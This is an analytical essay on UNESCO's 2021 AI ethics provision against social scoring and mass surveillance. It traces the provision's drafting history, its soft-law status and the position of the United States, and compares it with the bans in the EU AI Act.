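# UNESCO's provision against AI for social scoring and mass surveillance

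## What the provision says and how it entered the text

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science, culture and communication, had 193 member states in 2021. Each has a vote in its General Conference, which can adopt recommendations. In a recommendation, the states set out common principles and norms and invite one another to put them into effect at home. Recommendations are soft law, meaning that they create no legal obligations. On 23 November 2021, the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation").

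In the published text of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), paragraph 26 ends with the provision that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

The Recommendation defines neither term, so both have to be read in their ordinary sense. Social scoring is rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse for it. A city would be doing this if its software combined residents' unpaid fines, volunteer work and social media posts into a single rating, and people with low ratings were sent to the back of the queue for public housing. Many people have something like this in mind when they talk about China's social credit system. Mass surveillance is monitoring a population or a crowd without suspicion of the individuals in it. A police force does this if its cameras compare the face of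 every passenger in a railway station with a database. Either practice can exist without the other, since the station cameras rate nobody and the city could build its ratings from files it already holds.

### The place of the sentence in paragraph 26

Paragraph 26 belongs to the first of the Recommendation's ten principles, "Proportionality and Do No Harm". It opens with three tests for anyone deciding whether to use an AI system and which AI method to use:

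- The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
- It should not infringe the Recommendation's foundational values, and in particular its use "must not violate or abuse human rights".
- It should suit the context and rest on rigorous scientific foundations.

The sentence after the tests covers decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or which may involve life and death. For these, "final human determination should apply", meaning that a person, not the system, should make the final decision. The next sentence is the provision, which begins with "In particular".

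The placement of "in particular" is slightly odd. The provision makes better sense as an instance of the three tests than of the demand for a human decision, which comes just before it. A rule against using AI for some purpose is not an instance of a rule about who takes the final decision. Reading it as one might even seem to permit social scoring so long as an official signs off each score, which is hard to reconcile with the provision's unqualified wording. If the provision is instead an instance of the tests, the drafters picked out two purposes for which the use of AI is disproportionate or violates human rights, and ruled them out in advance instead of leaving them to case-by-case justification. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the paragraph at first consisted of the tests alone and the other two sentences came later.

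### Paragraph 26 in successive drafts

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed a regionally balanced group of 24 independent specialists, who wrote the first drafts. They worked online because of the pandemic. Paragraph 26 of their first version, dated 15 May (UNESCO, 2020), contains only the three tests. These were weaker than they later became. The second, for example, ruled out only an "excessive negative infringement" of the foundational values, which would allow a moderate one.

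UNESCO then consulted on this version from June to August 2020. According to the cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the public sent more than 800 responses online, more than 500 people took part in regional meetings, and about 500 more joined workshops run by partner organisations. Together they produced over 50,000 comments, which the expert group used to revise its text, finishing on 7 September 2020. The new paragraph 26 drops the word "excessive", requires a legitimate aim and a scientific basis for the method, and adds a sentence reserving life and death decisions for humans. The draft still doesn't mention social scoring or mass surveillance anywhere. The closest passage is a paragraph on public oversight, which lists criminal justice, law enforcement and welfare among the "human rights sensitive use cases" for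 which authorities might acquire AI.

The provision first appears in the text that government delegates approved on 25 June 2021. UNESCO (2021) circulated that text as the outcome of the intergovernmental meeting. Its paragraph 26 differs only trivially from the adopted version, in punctuation and a conjunction.

| Version | The three tests | Final human determination | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
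|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 15 May 2020 | Present; only "excessive" infringement of values ruled out | Absent | Absent |
| Expert group, 7 September 2020 | Any infringement ruled out; legitimate aim and scientific basis added | Life and death decisions | Absent |
| Intergovernmental meeting, 25 June 2021 | Extended to the choice to use AI at all; human rights added | Also decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse | Present |
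| General Conference, 23 November 2021 | As in June | As in June | As in June |

The provision was added after governments had taken over the text, in a round of changes that tightened every part of the paragraph. It does not appear in any draft the expert group issued.

### The negotiation between governments

Governments had two opportunities to change the wording. For the first, UNESCO sent them the September draft and asked for written comments before the end of 2020. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 48 member states and two observers replied, some proposing specific new wording, and the secretariat spent January and February 2021 working the replies into the text. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) confirms that the revised draft went out to member states in March.

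The second opportunity was the intergovernmental meeting, which governments held online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. About 300 people represented 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time, attended as an observer. In the April session, delegates got through only a small part of the text and left several early paragraphs in brackets, which usually means that the wording is not yet agreed. One of these was paragraph 25, which is next to the paragraph that now contains the provision.

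To make up time, the governments agreed to hold consultations between the two sessions. These took more than 40 hours, on 12 days spread over three weeks, and 130 experts from 70 countries took part. They covered paragraphs 26 to 134, for which governments had submitted over 300 amendments. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had already persuaded the delegates to discuss only amendments that were of high importance to the countries, dealt with substance and not style, preserved the effectiveness of a non-binding text, and avoided questions that delegates had already debated. Each government could explain its amendments, and many withdrew theirs when nobody else supported them. The consultations could not make decisions. In June the full meeting went through the results and approved most of the paragraphs one by one, though any government could ask to reopen a point, and some did.

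UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded many disagreements from these weeks, often naming the countries involved. Russia and Iran wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Singapore was worried about a passage on sharing code and datasets, and Japan was worried about closing the debate on legal personality for AI. Russia also got the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the preamble. Geingos did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance, and she recorded no state as proposing the provision or objecting to it. Her account does not mention China.

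Some delegations may have objected to the provision without their objections being recorded. Many of the reservations are in the record because a government asked for them to be included, so a delegation that argued against the provision at length and then gave way without asking for a note could have left no trace. Geingos also didn't try to summarise the debate on each of the 300 amendments. She wrote that some paragraphs had led to "lengthy debates over many hours" but didn't list them. Her account of the April session is also brief, because she had covered it in a separate preliminary report.

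*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes strong resistance by Russia, Iran and other countries to the general direction of the text. These countries defended a "sovereignist" approach, in which each state keeps control over how it regulates AI. Governments with that outlook may have disliked a sentence about their own surveillance, or they may have let it pass because the whole text was voluntary. Nothing in the record shows whether either happened.

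### When the provision went in, and who proposed it

The date given here is inferred from what others wrote about the text at the time. It is not based on the two documents that should settle it, which are the draft that UNESCO sent to member states in March 2021 and the compilation of proposed amendments that it circulated on 31 May (SHS/IGM-AIETHICS/2021/INT-JUN/1).

The best evidence comes from Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy and followed the negotiations closely. GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (30 April 2021) reviewed the draft then before governments. It complained that the call for final human determination covered only "life and death decisions", and quoted the sentence exactly as the expert group had written it in September. At least one part of paragraph 26 therefore changed between that draft and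 the text of 25 June. GPD did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance, although the provision on them directly follows the quoted sentence in the final text.

In August GPD published a second review, this time of the finished text, again under the title *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It listed the reference to AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance among the "positive changes", describing it as "additional language" that the Recommendation "now" contained. It also noted that the reference matched efforts elsewhere to ban such systems, including in the European Union, where the European Commission had proposed in April to ban social scoring.

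GPD's August review is stronger evidence than the provision's absence from its April review. The April review was mostly a list of complaints, and GPD, a human rights organisation, might have had no reason to mention a sentence it liked. In August, GPD compared the final text with earlier ones, including the draft it had examined in the spring, and treated the provision as new.

However, the secretariat did rewrite this part of the text at the start of 2021. Geingos reported that the delegates approved paragraph 25 in its original form after governments had withdrawn their amendments. Yet the approved paragraph lists more possible harms than the expert group's September version, including harms to human rights and to "communities and society at large". Those words must have come in with the March draft. The secretariat could have added the provision to the next paragraph at the same time,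 perhaps at the request of one of the 48 states that had sent comments.

A later date is more likely. The April session seems to have stopped short of paragraph 26, where the consultations between the sessions began, so any change that governments negotiated there would have been made in the weeks between the sessions or at the June session. The amendment behind it could be somewhat older, because the text that UNESCO circulated on 17 May already included amendments from the April session. If the provision did come in this way, at least one government thought it important enough to meet the chairperson's criteria, and enough others agreed for it to survive. It is not known which government that was. Given the timing, it could have been a European state that took the idea from the Commission's proposal, but no document from the negotiation supports this guess.

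### Adoption and announcement

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in Paris five months later, with the provision unchanged. All 193 member states, including China and the United Kingdom, backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2022). The magazine dated the vote to 25 November, but the Recommendation gives the date as 23 November.

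UNESCO's publicity gave prominence to the provision, which is one line in a long document. Its press release, which India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement* reproduced, has a section headed "Banning social scoring and mass surveillance", which states that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" the use of AI for both. UNESCO justified the ban by saying, as quoted in ITWeb, that such technologies are "very invasive", infringe human rights and fundamental freedoms, and are in broad use. Paragraph 26 contains no such explanation, so this is the nearest thing to an official rationale for the provision, although it came from UNESCO's staff and not from the governments that agreed on the wording.

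Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the work, gave the same reason to the press without naming any country or company. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported her remarks alongside a count by the British research firm Comparitech, which found that 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities were in China. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that applying the text was voluntary for states, and that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

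IPS also misquoted the provision, writing "and" instead of "or" between the two practices. UNESCO's announcement had the same "and". The "or" in the adopted text makes clear that the provision covers each practice separately, so a surveillance system does not have to score anyone to be covered. The word "bans" is an even looser paraphrase. Paragraph 26 does not contain "ban" or "prohibit". It uses "must not" for violations of human rights in the second test, but "should not" for social scoring and mass surveillance.

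## What the provision asks of a state

The provision doesn't say who should follow it, but paragraph 4 of UNESCO's published text addresses member states, both as users of AI and as the authorities that regulate everyone else's use. A government should therefore keep its own police and welfare offices from scoring people or monitoring whole crowds, and should also stop companies and city councils from doing so. According to paragraph 48, the main task is to put "effective measures" in place and ensure that others adhere to them.

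Companies receive "ethical guidance" directly, but the Recommendation mostly reaches them through their governments. Under a passage at the end of paragraph 120, which otherwise deals with monopolies, developers in countries that have adopted ethical standards on AI should respect those standards when they sell to countries without them. If backing the Recommendation counts as adopting such standards, a camera manufacturer should not supply a foreign police force with a system for mass surveillance.

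### Recommendations and conventions

UNESCO's General Conference can adopt conventions, which are treaties, as well as recommendations. UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the latest edition of a treaty that dates from 1945, requires a simple majority of the states present and voting for a recommendation and two thirds for a convention. Under UNESCO's separate rules of procedure, each state then decides whether to ratify or otherwise accept a convention. A convention does not bind a state that has not done so, even if that state voted for it. Recommendations remain soft law because states do not ratify them.

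| | Convention | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in the General Conference | Two thirds | Simple majority |
| Ratification or acceptance by each state | Needed before the state is bound | None |
| Submission to national authorities | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports to UNESCO on action taken | Required | Required |
| Legal obligation to carry out the contents | For states that ratify or accept | None |

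The duties to submit and to report are binding because they come from UNESCO's Constitution, not from the recommendation. Article IV(4) gives each member state one year from the end of the General Conference session to put a new recommendation before its "competent authorities", the bodies that can act on it under that country's system. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so the deadline for the AI Recommendation was 24 November 2022. Article VIII requires states to report on the action they have taken, at times the General Conference sets.

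A state therefore breaches an obligation to UNESCO if it never submits a report, but not if it runs a social scoring system. UNESCO can do little in either case. Its Constitution takes away a state's vote if the state falls too far behind on its contributions, but sets no penalty for failing to report. The Constitution also bars UNESCO from intervening in matters "essentially within" the "domestic jurisdiction" of member states, which many governments would say includes policing.

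### "On a voluntary basis"

The Recommendation's operative part asks member states to "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation". Russia added "on a voluntary basis" to stress that the text was non-binding. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, several delegations thought this was already understood, but the meeting accepted the amendment by consensus.

Those delegations were right about the law. The expert group's draft of September 2020 had no such phrase, and neither did UNESCO's *Recommendation concerning Education for International Understanding, Cooperation and Peace* (1974). The 1974 text asked states to apply its provisions by taking "whatever legislative or other steps may be required", yet it was no more binding than the AI Recommendation. Russia's amendment does not make reporting voluntary either, because a recommendation cannot change UNESCO's Constitution.

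The amendment may have mattered more politically. Governments can quote it when critics cite the provision against them. But it also gave other delegations a reason to resist further weakening. In the next paragraph, on the role of businesses, they agreed not to soften the language too much, partly because the words "voluntary basis" were now in the text. Earlier, when Russia and Iran wanted to add a reference to domestic legislation to a paragraph on open data, a large majority had similarly refused, arguing that the Recommendation was non-binding anyway.

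Governments also softened paragraph 135. Under the draft that UNESCO sent them in September 2020, states and other stakeholders "must respect, promote and protect" the Recommendation's principles and standards, but in the adopted version they "should". "Must" remains in other paragraphs, such as paragraph 16, under which human rights "must be respected", and paragraph 32, which requires the same for privacy. The text mostly uses "must" for duties that states already have under international law and "should" for what the Recommendation adds, though there are exceptions, such as paragraph 68, under which responsibility for AI "must always lie" with people or legal entities. Paragraph 26 fits this pattern. Its rule against violating human rights restates existing law, while its provision on social scoring and mass surveillance is a policy that states have agreed to recommend.

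### Passages that give the provision more weight

Paragraph 57 comes closest to instructions for a government on a particular system. Under it, member states and public authorities should assess the AI systems they already have and those they are considering. For the railway station cameras, the police would ask whether AI is appropriate at all, which method would be suitable, and whether using it would violate the state's human rights obligations. If it would, they should "prohibit its use".

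The expert group's September draft had no such prohibition. It asked authorities to check for conflicts with human rights but did not say what should happen if they found one. Governments added the prohibition and a request that the assessments be transparent. In exchange, they dropped the draft's wording that authorities "should be required" to assess their systems, and they replaced its standard of human rights "law, standards and principles" with only the state's own legal obligations, which differ from country to country.

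Under the provision, an authority that finds its system is for social scoring or mass surveillance does not need to complete the part of this assessment about which method would suit the system.

Paragraph 72 calls for safeguards to protect privacy, "including addressing concerns such as surveillance". The reference to surveillance is another addition to the September draft. It is broader than the provision because it would cover any surveillance, even the tapping of a single suspect's phone. It is also weaker, since a state can satisfy it by regulating surveillance without ending it.

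Under paragraph 141, nothing in the Recommendation may be interpreted as approval for acts contrary to human rights. If a police force used face recognition on the residents of one neighbourhood and successfully argued that this was too small to be *mass* surveillance, it still could not claim that UNESCO had approved the system. The September draft already had this safeguard. The final version adds that the Recommendation does not replace, alter or otherwise prejudice states' obligations or rights under international law. Because this covers rights, a government could also quote it to defend its sovereignty.

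### Binding duties on privacy

The most important of those obligations is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. It protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. Interference is unlawful if no law authorises it. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained in its *General Comment No. 16* (1988) that interference can be arbitrary even if the law authorises it, and that it must be reasonable in the circumstances. The police at the railway station would therefore need both a legal basis for the cameras and a reason good enough to justify checking every passenger.

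The Covenant therefore does not rule out mass surveillance in every case. The UN human rights office concluded in 2014 that a bulk surveillance programme may be arbitrary even if it has a legitimate aim and a clear legal basis. The European Court of Human Rights, applying the similar right in the European Convention, was more permissive. It held in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that a state may intercept communications in bulk if the safeguards are strong enough, though it found that Britain's had been too weak. The UNESCO provision contains no such exception, so it is stricter than these treaties, but unlike them it is not legally binding.

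The provision would be redundant if paragraph 11 created an exception to it, because paragraph 26 already requires every use of AI to be proportionate and to respect human rights. A government might argue for such an exception because paragraph 11 allows states to weigh the Recommendation's principles against one another in context, and accepts limits on human rights that are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. On this reading, mass surveillance would be acceptable whenever it passed that test.

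The United Kingdom and Singapore asked the rapporteur to record that they would have preferred the wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. The adopted text calls privacy a right without that qualification. Their note was about how the text describes the right, not about the provision on social scoring and mass surveillance, but governments that carry out surveillance have an obvious interest in limiting the protection to "arbitrary" interference.

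Not every member state is a party to the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Singapore has not signed it. In those countries, Article 17 therefore cannot supply the "human rights law obligations" that would trigger a prohibition under paragraph 57. Other treaties can supply some of them. China and Singapore have both joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, which protects children's privacy in almost the same terms as Article 17.

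Social scoring is harder to bring under existing treaties, since none of the main human rights treaties mentions it. Article 17 could apply to the collection of the data, but a challenge to the score itself would probably have to focus on its consequences. If a low score put people last in the queue for public housing, they might rely on the rights to housing and equal treatment in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified but the United States has not.

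### Whether a non-binding text changes anything

International lawyers have argued for decades about what soft law is worth. Prosper Weil, a French scholar and one of its best-known critics, argued in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983) that treating non-binding texts as a weaker kind of law blurs the line between what states must do and what they have merely said, and so damages the rules that do bind them. A more practical objection is that a government intent on watching its population loses little by agreeing to a sentence it can ignore. When journalists raised the Recommendation's status at its launch, UNESCO officials did not really answer the question. They replied, as IPS reported, that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

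GPD, whose worry was close to Weil's, warned that by writing about "ethics", UNESCO might suggest that human rights law was inadequate and help governments that wanted to escape their obligations under it. Some delegations shared this concern and insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. The words added to paragraph 141 also favor that hierarchy.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, however, argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is easier to agree on, they give up less sovereignty, and they can learn about a problem before they commit themselves. It can also be a step towards binding rules. Despite its criticism, GPD thought that, with no global treaty on AI in prospect, many states would turn to the Recommendation for guidance on their own policies and cite it in other negotiations.

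UNESCO's earlier work on bioethics is a test of these predictions. Its General Conference adopted a declaration on the human genome in November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later. In the preamble to UNESCO's *International Declaration on Human Genetic Data* (2003), member states welcomed the influence of the 1997 text on "legislation, regulations, norms and standards". This is weak evidence, since UNESCO's members were praising their own work and the passage names no law. The declarations clearly led to more soft law, since UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) recalls both earlier ones and the AI Recommendation cites the 2005 text.

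Its effect on binding law is harder to establish. The closest parallel to the provision is Article 11 of the genome declaration, which singles out the reproductive cloning of human beings as a practice states should not permit. Many countries did ban it, but the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, had alarmed governments in February 1997, months before UNESCO's text existed. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998, too soon for the declaration to be a likely cause. France and Germany then proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001. The talks failed because states could not agree whether to ban cloning for research as well, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for another non-binding declaration.

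So a UNESCO ban may have helped some national legislators, but no global treaty followed, even on a practice that hardly any government wanted to defend. The provision is less likely to lead to a treaty, because many governments already use AI for surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it but doesn't ban social scoring or mass surveillance. It requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

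### The position of the United States

The United States had no vote on the Recommendation. It had left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in July 2023, according to Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026* (2025). A returning state does not have to accept existing recommendations one by one, so the United States became one of the member states the text addresses. It is less clear whether the United States ever had to submit the text to its national authorities, because the one-year deadline had passed before it rejoined.

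On 22 July 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO again. The U.S. State Department (2025) said that the country would remain a full member until the withdrawal took effect on 31 December 2026. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice. In early December 2026 the United States is therefore still a member, and there is no sign that it has reversed its decision. At the end of September, 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report on another American withdrawal, still listed UNESCO among the bodies that the United States had announced it would leave.

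In its announcement, *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (Bruce, 2025), the State Department objected to the admission of Palestine, UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals, and what it called "divisive social and cultural causes". It did not give AI as a reason for withdrawing.

From January the Recommendation will no longer address the United States as a member state, and the country will have no duty to report on it. American companies will still be among the "AI actors" the text is meant to guide. The United States will also remain bound by the Covenant, which it ratified in 1992, although the Senate declared at the time that the main articles would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. A later government could rejoin UNESCO simply by depositing a new instrument of acceptance.

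## Deciding whether a system is covered, under UNESCO's text and under the EU AI Act

Anyone applying the provision to a system has to decide whether it is an AI system and whether someone uses it for social scoring or mass surveillance.

Whether a system counts as AI under UNESCO's text is usually easy to decide, because the text describes AI broadly. Paragraph 2 gives no single definition, since any definition would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems as those that can process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and its examples include both machine learning and older methods such as search, scheduling and reasoning from stored knowledge. It also mentions "a capacity to learn", so software that only applies rules written by its programmers is a borderline case. The provision does not cover scoring or surveillance done without AI, such as by a clerk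 who adds up points in a ledger or a guard who watches screens, even if the result is oppressive.

The second question is about purpose, so the answer depends on how the operator uses a system, not on what the system could do. Suppose a railway company installs cameras to count passengers, and a later software update lets the police identify them. The provision would apply once the police started using the update to identify passengers.

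Purpose is also easy to dispute. A police force could say that its purpose is to find one missing child and that scanning everyone else's face is only the means. If that argument were accepted, the provision would cover almost nothing, since most governments that watch people do so for some further purpose. It makes more sense to ask what the system does to the people it is used on.

### What the text leaves open

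The missing definitions matter most in borderline cases. The text does not specify how many people a system must monitor before the surveillance is "mass", or whether cameras that measure crowd density without identifying anyone count as surveillance. It is also unclear whether a social score must combine data from different parts of a person's life, as many people would assume, or whether any rating counts. There is no exception for a kidnapping or an imminent attack. GPD criticised the final text for leaving other terms undefined, such as "just" societies, because states could interpret them subjectively. States could do the same with "social scoring" and "mass surveillance".

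The provision contains no words limiting it to scoring and surveillance with irreversible or life-and-death effects, and the drafting history is evidence against that reading. But a government could also use the unclear link made by "in particular" to argue for such a limit. A welfare office that recalculated its scores every month might then not be covered.

### An absolute bar or a qualified one

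On an absolute reading, AI should never be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The provision states no exceptions, although the drafters left room for them elsewhere. Paragraph 36, for example, keeps life and death decisions from AI systems only "as a rule". GPD also understood the text as calling for a prohibition.

Paragraph 26 can be read as allowing exceptions that meet the test in paragraph 11, because that test applies to "all the values and principles outlined below", including paragraph 26. On that reading, a state could defend live face recognition at a summit if a statute authorised it and no less intrusive measure would protect the delegates.

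Apart from making the provision redundant, this reading has two problems. Paragraph 11 sets conditions that every limit on human rights has to meet, but it doesn't follow that states may do anything that meets them. The paragraph is also about tensions between principles, so the government needs a principle that supports its case. The principle of "safety and security" in paragraph 27 covers harm caused by AI systems and attacks on them, not crime or terrorism. The value of living in peaceful societies is a better candidate, though paragraph 24 adds that AI should not undermine people's freedom.

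The absolute reading is therefore stronger, but a government that cannot plead necessity can still argue that its cameras are looking for 200 wanted people and that this is not mass surveillance. It helps to apply both readings when judging a state's record. If a system fails even the qualified one, the state has not honoured the provision, whatever one thinks of paragraph 11.

### Social scoring under the EU AI Act

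The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and much more detailed than UNESCO's text. Its Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and the bans discussed here have applied since 2 February 2025. On 4 February, the Commission approved guidelines on how to interpret them. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, all the language versions have been available since 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

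The Act defines AI more narrowly than UNESCO does. To count as AI under the Act, a system has to infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system for social scoring. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the elements, all of which have to be present:

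1. The system evaluates or classifies people or groups of people. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label.
2. It does so over "a certain period of time". A single rating based on one specific context is normally not enough.
3. It relies on social behaviour, or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted. Paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules are all social behaviour.
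4. The score leads to worse treatment, or could do so. Extra inspections count even if they cause no damage, and so can rewards for other people, such as priority for housing.
5. The treatment either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

Most disputes are likely to be about the fifth element. The city that sends residents to the back of the housing queue over their social media posts would easily meet it. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a municipality withdraws benefits from residents partly because they return library books late or do too little volunteering. By contrast, a car insurer may charge a customer more if a device in the car shows that they speed, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. But a life insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to set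 its premiums.

An organisation cannot avoid the ban simply by adding a human decision-maker, because the score only has to play a "sufficiently important role" in the outcome. It also cannot avoid the ban by buying the score from another company. When an authority investigates, the supplier and the user have to show that the practice is legitimate.

The ban was narrower in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which covered only ratings of people's "trustworthiness" by public authorities or on their behalf. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* traces the ban to the social credit system that China announced in 2014, and points out that public and private bodies in Europe score people too. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's governments, proposed extending the ban to private companies, and the European Parliament did the same in June 2023. The final Act doesn't limit the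 ban to public authorities or to ratings of trustworthiness. UNESCO's provision never had these limits, so in June 2021 it was broader than the EU proposal that may have inspired it.

### Surveillance under the EU AI Act

The Act has no general ban on mass surveillance. It restricts particular techniques instead, above all remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under Article 5(1)(h), the police may not do this in real time in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

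- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, such as murder or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

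These exceptions apply only where national law provides for them, and a country may allow fewer or none. The police must be looking for a specific person. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused, they must stop and delete the data. No one may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based on a match alone.

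The ban also leaves out two uses of AI that UNESCO's provision could cover. One is a supermarket scanning its customers' faces for its own purposes, although data protection law restricts this. The other is a ministry monitoring everyone's social media posts, which the ban doesn't apply to because it covers only physical places.

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its database by scraping the internet this way. The ban has no exception for the police, but it does not affect a force that compares faces with its own photographs of wanted people.

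Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the Commission reads this exclusion narrowly. UNESCO's text has no such exclusion. Paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to issues within UNESCO's mandate, and a government could argue that spying has little to do with education, science or culture. But paragraph 2 lists "security and policing" among the areas in which AI raises ethical issues.

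The rules on social scoring, scraping and real-time identification have not changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The regulation also postponed the duties on many "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet strict requirements, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category includes credit scoring and many forms of biometric identification.

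### Five cases

| Case | UNESCO's provision | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score built on financial data | Fits a broad sense of social scoring, but governments probably did not mean it | Allowed if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate |
| Welfare-fraud score built on unrelated data, as in the Dutch SyRI system | Social scoring, if the software is AI | Prohibited, if the software is AI |
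| Live face recognition of a crowd by police | Ruled out on the absolute reading; on the qualified one, depends on necessity and proportionality | Prohibited unless an exception applies and a court or independent authority agrees |
| The same cameras run by an intelligence service | Same answer as for the police | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively for national security |
| Later search of recorded footage | Depends on how many people the search is about | Not prohibited under Article 5(1)(h); high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

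A credit score may meet the first few elements of the ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act and fall outside it only because the lender uses financial data for a financial decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is a form of profiling, and the European Commission thinks such profiling can be an "evaluation" under Article 5. EU consumer credit law also forbids lenders to take data for these decisions from social networks.

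UNESCO's text does not distinguish between related and unrelated data. Read literally, "social scoring" could include a bank rating customers on how they repay their debts and charging some of them more. Governments are unlikely to have meant to outlaw this, since credit scoring is common and nothing in the record suggests that they discussed it. A state could sensibly borrow the EU's distinction to limit the term, but it could not claim that the Recommendation requires this.

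The Dutch government used SyRI to look for benefit fraud. It could combine records such as people's work, taxes, fines, debts, education and health insurance, and flag people for investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because the system was too opaque. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check how it worked.

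Being singled out for an investigation is unfavourable treatment under the Act, so whether the system is covered depends mainly on the data it uses. The Commission accepts that a welfare agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to a benefit. It objects to data with no apparent connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or behaviour on social platforms. Tax records would probably be acceptable, but education records are harder to justify.

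It is also uncertain whether SyRI was AI. The government denied that the software was self-learning. If it only applied fixed rules, it would fall outside the Act and might fall outside UNESCO's text too. The European Commission also does not treat every fraud algorithm as prohibited social scoring. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists algorithms that flag housing benefit recipients for fraud as likely high-risk systems.

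The choice between the two readings of UNESCO's provision matters most for live face recognition. A police force that checks a crowd against a list of everyone wanted for any offence would breach the Act, and would have trouble showing that the check was proportionate under paragraph 11. If the police instead scan a station for one abducted child, with a judge's approval and under a national law, they comply with the Act and probably satisfy the qualified reading. On the absolute reading, this scan would still depart from UNESCO's provision, because the system examines every passenger.

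If an intelligence service uses the same cameras on the same passengers as the police, but only for national security, the EU AI Act does not cover the system. If the service lets the police use the system to catch ordinary criminals, the Act applies to that use. Outsiders cannot easily check how the system is used, because intelligence services rarely publish what they do with their cameras.

The EU AI Act's ban on real-time identification also covers footage searched after a short delay, so the police cannot avoid it by waiting a few minutes. For older recordings, Article 26 forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a genuine threat or a missing person. It also requires the police to request authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a suspect, except when they are first trying to identify one from facts linked to the offence. These duties fall under the Act's high-risk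 rules and do not apply until December 2027. Police systems already on the market by then may have until August 2030 to comply if their design does not change significantly. In the meantime, EU data protection law allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

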